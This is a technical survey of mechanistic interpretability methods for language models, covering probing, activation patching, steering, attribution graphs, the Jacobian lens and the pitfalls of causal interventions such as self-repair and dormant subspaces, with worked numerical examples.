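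To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers reduce that information and check how the model's performance changes. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so the change should make every plausible probe for the property less certain. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. The model's performance must then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model that has read "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing information about number should move both towards 50%. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the intervention has disturbed tense, and the result is not evidence that the model uses number.

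To test whether a model made an error because it misrepresented a word, researchers correct the word's activation. For example, they change BERT's activation for "waltzes" until probes classify it as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation had misrepresented the word. A plot with "waltzes" among the verbs would suggest the same explanation but couldn't confirm that the misrepresentation caused the error.

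No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property, so Harding treats the conditions as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes a similar view of information and use. But it aims for a general account that doesn't depend on a particular task, and it drops the third condition on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. An experiment still needs a task, because it has to measure both I(Z; h) and the change in performance on some set of inputs.

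### A stricter standard for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what more a representation of truth needs before it is useful to call it a belief. They propose four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions that the model should be able to answer, the representation mostly marks true statements as true.
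- Coherence: it respects logic and paraphrase. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: one way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model draws on it, in the way one would expect of a belief, to decide what to write.

Accuracy alone is a poor test. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a published probe for truth that was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to 40–60%. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be both coherent and accurate on uncontroversial facts. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction for truth seems to differ between plain and negated statements about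 cities.

The hardest requirement to test is that the model uses the representation. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should prefer "is" to "are". Beliefs don't lead to such simple predictions, because a deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers pushed its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence of use. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third condition redundant here, since any representation that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

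Most probes also detect concepts rather than beliefs. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a concept, such as *cat*, from a proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. Researchers can train probes for propositions, but the standard method needs a separate probe for each, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because they think its behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This may be less of a problem with newer models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that gives an event a probability of 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. These responses conflict because, if the bet wins two dollars for every dollar risked, its average gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.80 dollars per dollar risked. Such conflicts are much rarer in the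 most capable models. In weaker models, the answers sometimes fit a single underlying estimate that the model converts into numbers inconsistently. The study also found that beliefs change as a model reasons in writing, so a belief measured at the start may not be the one the answer is based on.

### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a technique that overwrites activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on different input. Other researchers call it causal tracing or interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs:

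1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the prediction moves towards "Paris", the replacement activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context. Researchers repeat the third run for other layers, positions and pairs of prompts to find where the model carries the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching won't locate anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer to both is a place. It also moves thousands of numbers at once, so a successful patch shows that something at that position matters, but not which concept it is.

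The results depend partly on how researchers measure them. If a patch raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.1% to 5%, the gain is small in percentage points (4.9) and large as a ratio (fiftyfold). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures, and different ways of making the second prompt, could lead to different conclusions about a model. It recommends replacing words with similar ones, as in the landmark example, and reports tentative evidence that some alternatives make the model behave abnormally.

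### Steering

Steering is more specific because it changes an activation along one direction. Researchers often use the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts as the direction. They then try several strengths, layers and positions, with random directions as a control. If only the chosen direction changes the output in the way expected for the concept, moving along it is enough to produce the behaviour. The model may still not rely on that direction without steering.

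Steering is more informative when a hypothesis also predicts where it will work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and strengthened one for "green" at each token position in turn. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. If the "green" feature simply made the model say "green", it should have worked at later positions too, so the result is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

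### Attribution graphs

Patching and steering work best when researchers already suspect a particular part of the model. An attribution graph helps them find suspects. It is a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on one another and on the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward parts using a small number of active features. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features in total.
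2. For a given prompt, they add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and hold the attention weights at the values from the original run. The result is a replacement model that gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on later ones, A = a × w, where a is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the later feature's input.
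4. They remove the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes in the graph to a tenth and the share of behaviour it explains by only 20%.
5. They group features with related meanings by hand and label the groups.
6. They change those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is essential because the replacement model might reach the same output by a different route. Without the corrections in step 2, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. The intervention results mostly agreed with the general outline of the graphs.

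Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph shows what information attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was on where the model attended. Kamath and colleagues later developed query-key attribution to explain why heads attend where they do, and used it to find the concordance heads.

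### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. An attention heatmap would do little to distinguish these possibilities, because the model might attend to "Dallas" in either case.

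The attribution graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, although the word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt. Separately, "capital" features activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features promoted "say Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues labelled these groups, then tested them in the original model by inhibiting each one, which meant setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.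 General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such different and sensible errors.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should not have produced the capital of California. Other replacements also worked, though places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

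This case provides evidence for all three of the claims that people tend to conflate when they interpret attention and clusters. The "Texas" features are present, the answer depends on them, and we know roughly what comes before and after them. The explanation is still incomplete, because the swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer, and the graph doesn't explain why attention heads moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

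The Dallas example is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe their examples as existence proofs and as a biased sample, so we can't infer from the Dallas result how often the model reasons in two steps. Anthropic has since released tools for making such graphs and used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

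### Representations available for report and reasoning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, tests one kind of representation on many prompts. Its central idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's activity is unconscious, but a small part enters a shared workspace where many other processes can use it. An image that pops into your head is one example (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). The study looks for a similar division in Claude models and takes no position on whether they have experiences.

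The researchers find these representations with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final activations, at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then converting the result to token scores in the model's usual way gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many contexts removes effects specific to one prompt. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction at each layer. J-space is the researchers' name for all the sums that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can form.

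To test whether the model uses a word it hasn't said, they swap two directions. Let V be a table whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let c be the pair of numbers that says how much of each the activation h contains. The new activation is

h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two numbers. If h contains 3 of "spider" and 0 of "ant", the result contains 0 and 3, and everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, swaps put the expected new answer first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

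One objection is that the "spider" direction might already partly encode the answer, "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. The researchers therefore compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which is consistent with the model identifying the animal first and then recalling how many legs it has.

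The researchers also tested whether the rest of the activation could have the same effect. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it produced the expected answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. A method that looks only for the largest differences between activations could easily miss the part that most affects the answer.

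A readable concept may be used in some tasks and not others. The clearest evidence comes from eight short passages, each in an identifiable language. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the text or checking for a sentence in another language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model now identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in its language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. This supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task. Hugging Face's *J-Space* interprets the result as evidence of two routes for using the same fact and adds that calling one of them conscious would be premature.

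Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position had similarly selective effects on Sonnet 4.5. The researchers kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that they would not simply block its answer. When they removed directions over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge tests was essentially unaffected. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

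The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. This figure doesn't measure its share of the computation, but the ablations also suggest that much ordinary text prediction needs little from the J-space. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Because the lens is defined by effects on future words, some connection with what a model can report is built in. The results for intermediate steps are stronger evidence, because the word "spider" never appears in the answer.

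In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Ablating these representations largely reversed the improvement. This is much better evidence that a moral concept affects a model's behaviour than a cluster of moral sentences would be. But the researchers had deliberately trained these representations into the model, and the experiment doesn't show how the model gets from "honest" to a particular choice.

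### Cheaper readings checked against ablation

Testing every head and feature on every prompt would take an enormous number of runs. Checking a method of reading the model against interventions once, and then using that method alone, takes far fewer. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) argues for this approach with UNPACK, a method that needs only one ordinary run of the model and no further training.

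UNPACK starts from the score of the predicted token and divides the credit for it among the parts of the model that contributed, then works backwards in the same way until it reaches the input. At an attention head, it divides credit among the components that supplied the value, the query and the key, so it assigns some credit for where the head attended as well as for what it copied. Like attribution graphs, it holds the attention weights at their actual values.

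The method also measures how strongly an earlier component affects a later head's attention, using the standard deviation, across positions, of what the component adds to the head's query-key scores. If the component adds 5 at every position, this measure is correctly zero, because the softmax cancels the addition and the attention weights don't change. Adding 5 at only one position would move attention there.

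Chen and colleagues checked these scores by removing each component's contribution from the input to later attention or feed-forward parts and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and this drop in performance was 0.72 to 0.96 in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Bogdan and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, 0.22, between receiver-head attention and a sentence's influence, although the two studies measured different things.

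UNPACK also recovered connections that other researchers had established by patching. In GPT-2 small, a group of heads completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". For three connections in this group, the expected type of earlier head appeared in at least 95% of UNPACK's traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. UNPACK also identified whether each connection ran through queries, keys or values.

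But a large contribution didn't always mean a large effect on the task. Components in the first layer showed large contributions on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task. Chen and colleagues showed this by running UNPACK on matched prompts without the repeated name. In layers 2 to 6, the heads known to matter appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the traces, while the first-layer components appeared almost as often as before. In layers 7 and 8, the comparison is less decisive because the known heads appeared only about 15 points less often, and the drop for some other components was as large as 19 points.

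These checks make a good case for using UNPACK to choose which components to test, and perhaps for relying on it alone for similar models and tasks. They don't validate it for a concept such as honesty, because the ablations measured average damage to text prediction and the known connections concern copying a name. Before using such scores alone to explain why a model gave an honest answer, researchers should check on a sample of those answers that removing the highest-scoring components makes the model less honest, and that removing other components from the same layers doesn't.

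## How far interventions settle the question

An ablation can fail to change a model's behaviour even when the removed part normally matters, because other parts may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to do without them.

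Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. This self-repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. On some prompts the model overcorrected, so removing a head that supports an answer can strengthen that answer.

Some self-repair needs no backup component. Before a model computes its output scores, it rescales the final activation to a standard size. Suppose this activation is (6, 4), the first entry supports the right answer, and one head supplied 3 of the 6. Dividing by the length, 7.2, gives a first entry of 0.83. Without the head, the activation is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives 0.60. Dividing by 7.2 would have given 0.42, so rescaling made up for 44% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda also found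 that a few neurons normally cancel part of what the head writes, and cancel less of it once the head is gone.

Kamath and colleagues may have seen another form of compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Query-key attribution suggested that the relevant heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead, but they had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same result.

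Freezing the rest of the model is also the best way to address this doubt. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score for "Sally" and a backup adds 2.5 when that head is ablated. An ordinary ablation then lowers the score by only 0.5, which measures how much the model depends on the head. With the backup frozen, the score falls by the full 3, which is what the head contributes in a normal run. Because compensation usually makes effects look too small, it gives much less reason to doubt positive results, such as the collapse after retrieval heads were masked.

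### Facts recalled by several paths

A model can also give the same answer after losing one component because another component already had the same function. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found several functionally equivalent paths for the same fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, often ones that skipped layers. Suppose two paths each add 3 to the right answer's score, for a total of 6, and its closest rival scores 2. Removing one path lowers the right answer's score to 3, which is still the highest, so the answer changes only if both paths are removed. Because the score falls when one path is removed, this redundancy is visible in the output scores, unlike self-repair.

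Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion about single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas much earlier work had labelled neurons by the texts that activate them. To test their hypotheses, they switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap therefore regard facts as distributed but still readable. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts asking who wrote the fourth Gospel.

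A neuron that adds "John" may help a model recall who wrote the fourth Gospel even if the model still answers correctly after the neuron is removed. Researchers could use the neurons' readable labels to choose several to remove together. They would then need to check that the removal specifically impairs recall of this fact, because a neuron that adds "John" also contributes to recalling other facts.

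### Effects through a dormant pathway

The opposite error is to find an effect that the unaltered model never produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch an activation along a single direction.

Take an activation with two entries. The first is 1 if Mary comes before John in a sentence and −1 if she comes after, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every sentence, but later layers would respond if it changed, because they compute 2 × (second entry). Researchers now patch from a sentence with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (−1, 0):

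| What they patch | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

The two activations lie at 1/√2 and −1/√2 along the diagonal, so they are √2 apart. Moving the second activation by √2 in that direction adds (1, 1) to it, which gives (0, 1). The diagonal correlates with the order of the names because of the first entry and influences the output because of the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily combine the two.

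Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. In their task, the model reads about Mary and John, then completes "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the order of the names to later heads, and had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward part of layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They applied this method to the neurons of that feed-forward part and to the activation after layer 8. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

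| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons, layer 8 | Activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the part that can affect later steps | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Only the disconnected part | 0 | 13.9 |
| Everything at that location | −8 | 123.6 |

Patching the learned direction in the feed-forward neurons had a sizeable effect, but patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. The layer has many disconnected directions, which don't affect its output, because its output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

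They regard the direction in the activation after layer 8 as a success. It hardly needs its disconnected part, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive. (For the activation, "disconnected" means only that three of those heads can't read it with their query matrices.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two-entry example shows why the definition is open to dispute. One could describe the same activation by its two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both vary with the order of the names, and they push the output in opposite directions, so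 their effects normally cancel. Under this description, patching one diagonal would reveal a real influence that the other hides.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible for real models, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Under either description, the name order does not affect the output through this activation in a normal run, as patching the whole activation shows.

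### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use the same comparison as a general control. They prove that if researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, the diagonals have effects of 2 and −2, and the whole has an effect of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept better.

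In published results, patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation or input. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of locating concepts, distributed alignment search scores a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B film reviews and found that patching one learned direction in the final activation moved the output 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire review. The usual training objective rewards larger effects without limit. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

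A direction trained to produce a target effect will tend to produce it, so a match isn't strong evidence by itself either. Even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7 compared with 123.6). The stronger evidence for that direction is a similar one they calculated from the later heads' attention, which had an effect of 111.5 without being trained to have a large effect.

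### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Suppose a network detects whether exactly one of two statements is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true, or it might check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both algorithms always give the same outputs, so researchers would have to intervene on the intermediate steps to find out which one the network uses.

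*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that interventions may not settle the question. In its experiments on small networks, several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A single algorithm could also match several subspaces of the network equally well.

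Some of these explanations may not be rivals. If a model has two equivalent paths for a fact, two different circuits can both be correct. Researchers can also describe one computation in different units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features. Explanations that do conflict should predict different results for some new input or intervention, which researchers can test. They would soon run out of new cases for the network in the example, which has only four possible inputs, but not for a language model.

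*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, researchers can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. The proof puts no limit on the map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. It also assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.

The map can then act as a lookup table. For example, the network's four inputs might produce activations of 0.3, 1.7, 2.2 and 5.9, with 1.7 and 2.2 coming from the inputs with exactly one true statement. A map can translate those two numbers as "exactly one" and the others as "not exactly one", even if the numbers follow no pattern. An intervention that sets the variable to "exactly one" can then replace 0.3 with 1.7, and the network continues as it would for an input with exactly one true statement. The map would fail if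 inputs of both kinds produced 1.7, so the proof requires different inputs to produce different activations.

In experiments on two tasks, including the one about Mary and John, such maps reached nearly perfect accuracy even on networks with random weights. The paper acknowledges that the proof can be seen as a form of overfitting, but the learned maps also worked on unseen test data.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a claim about a network's algorithm has to include which maps are allowed. The claim that a network contains a given algorithm is almost empty if arbitrary maps are allowed, but can easily be false if only linear maps are. Linear maps are also a reasonable choice because later layers can easily use linearly decodable information. The paper adds that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly,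 although small recurrent networks have done so. This is limited reassurance, since most searches have used linear methods.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also recommends linear maps where researchers have reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task.

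### Activations that never occur

The patched activation (0, 1) in the earlier example never arises from a real sentence. Strong steering can take a model much further from its usual activations. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an informal project, pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 feed-forward neurons up and down in turn and asked the model "Who are you?" The first push was 1.25 times as long as a typical activation at that layer. A push of that relative length, at right angles to the activation, turns it by about 51°.

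In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. When one neuron's activation was increased, the model said "I am a smallpox virus." This is poor evidence that the neuron normally represents smallpox or is related to the model's identity. Under strong interventions, about a third of replies changed when only the other prompts processed at the same time were different. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in reruns.

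Smaller changes are easier to defend. For example, Kamath and colleagues used moderate steering to change Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the colour of a banana. Patching uses values from a real run, but the resulting combination can still be unnatural. Makelov and colleagues took both positions along their misleading direction from real sentences. They detected the problem by measuring what the feed-forward layer passed on to later heads. This output normally hardly depended on the order of the names, but it depended on it strongly after the patch.

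### Making a causal claim stronger

Suppose researchers claim that a model uses a direction to represent whether a statement is true. They can start by predicting which outputs should change when they intervene on that direction and which should not. Shifting the model's representation of "Paris is the capital of France" towards false should change its answer to a question that depends on this fact, but not its grammar or its answers about Japan. If the model answers "No" more often to all questions, the direction may only control a preference for that word.

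The controls should match the method that produced the direction. If researchers trained the direction on labels, they can train another on scrambled labels. If they trained it to have a large effect, they can compare that effect with the effect of patching the whole activation and repeat the search in a network with random weights. If an ablation has no effect, they can freeze the later attention patterns and look for a change in the output scores.

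The size of the change should stay within the range of values that real true and false statements produce along the direction. Reporting the smallest change that works also helps, since an effect that appears only at extreme strengths is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

Finally, researchers should test the direction on new subjects and new forms of question. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search can overfit when the training sentences contain only a few names. But new prompts can't replace the other checks, because their misleading direction still worked on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. Only a comparison with the whole layer exposed it.
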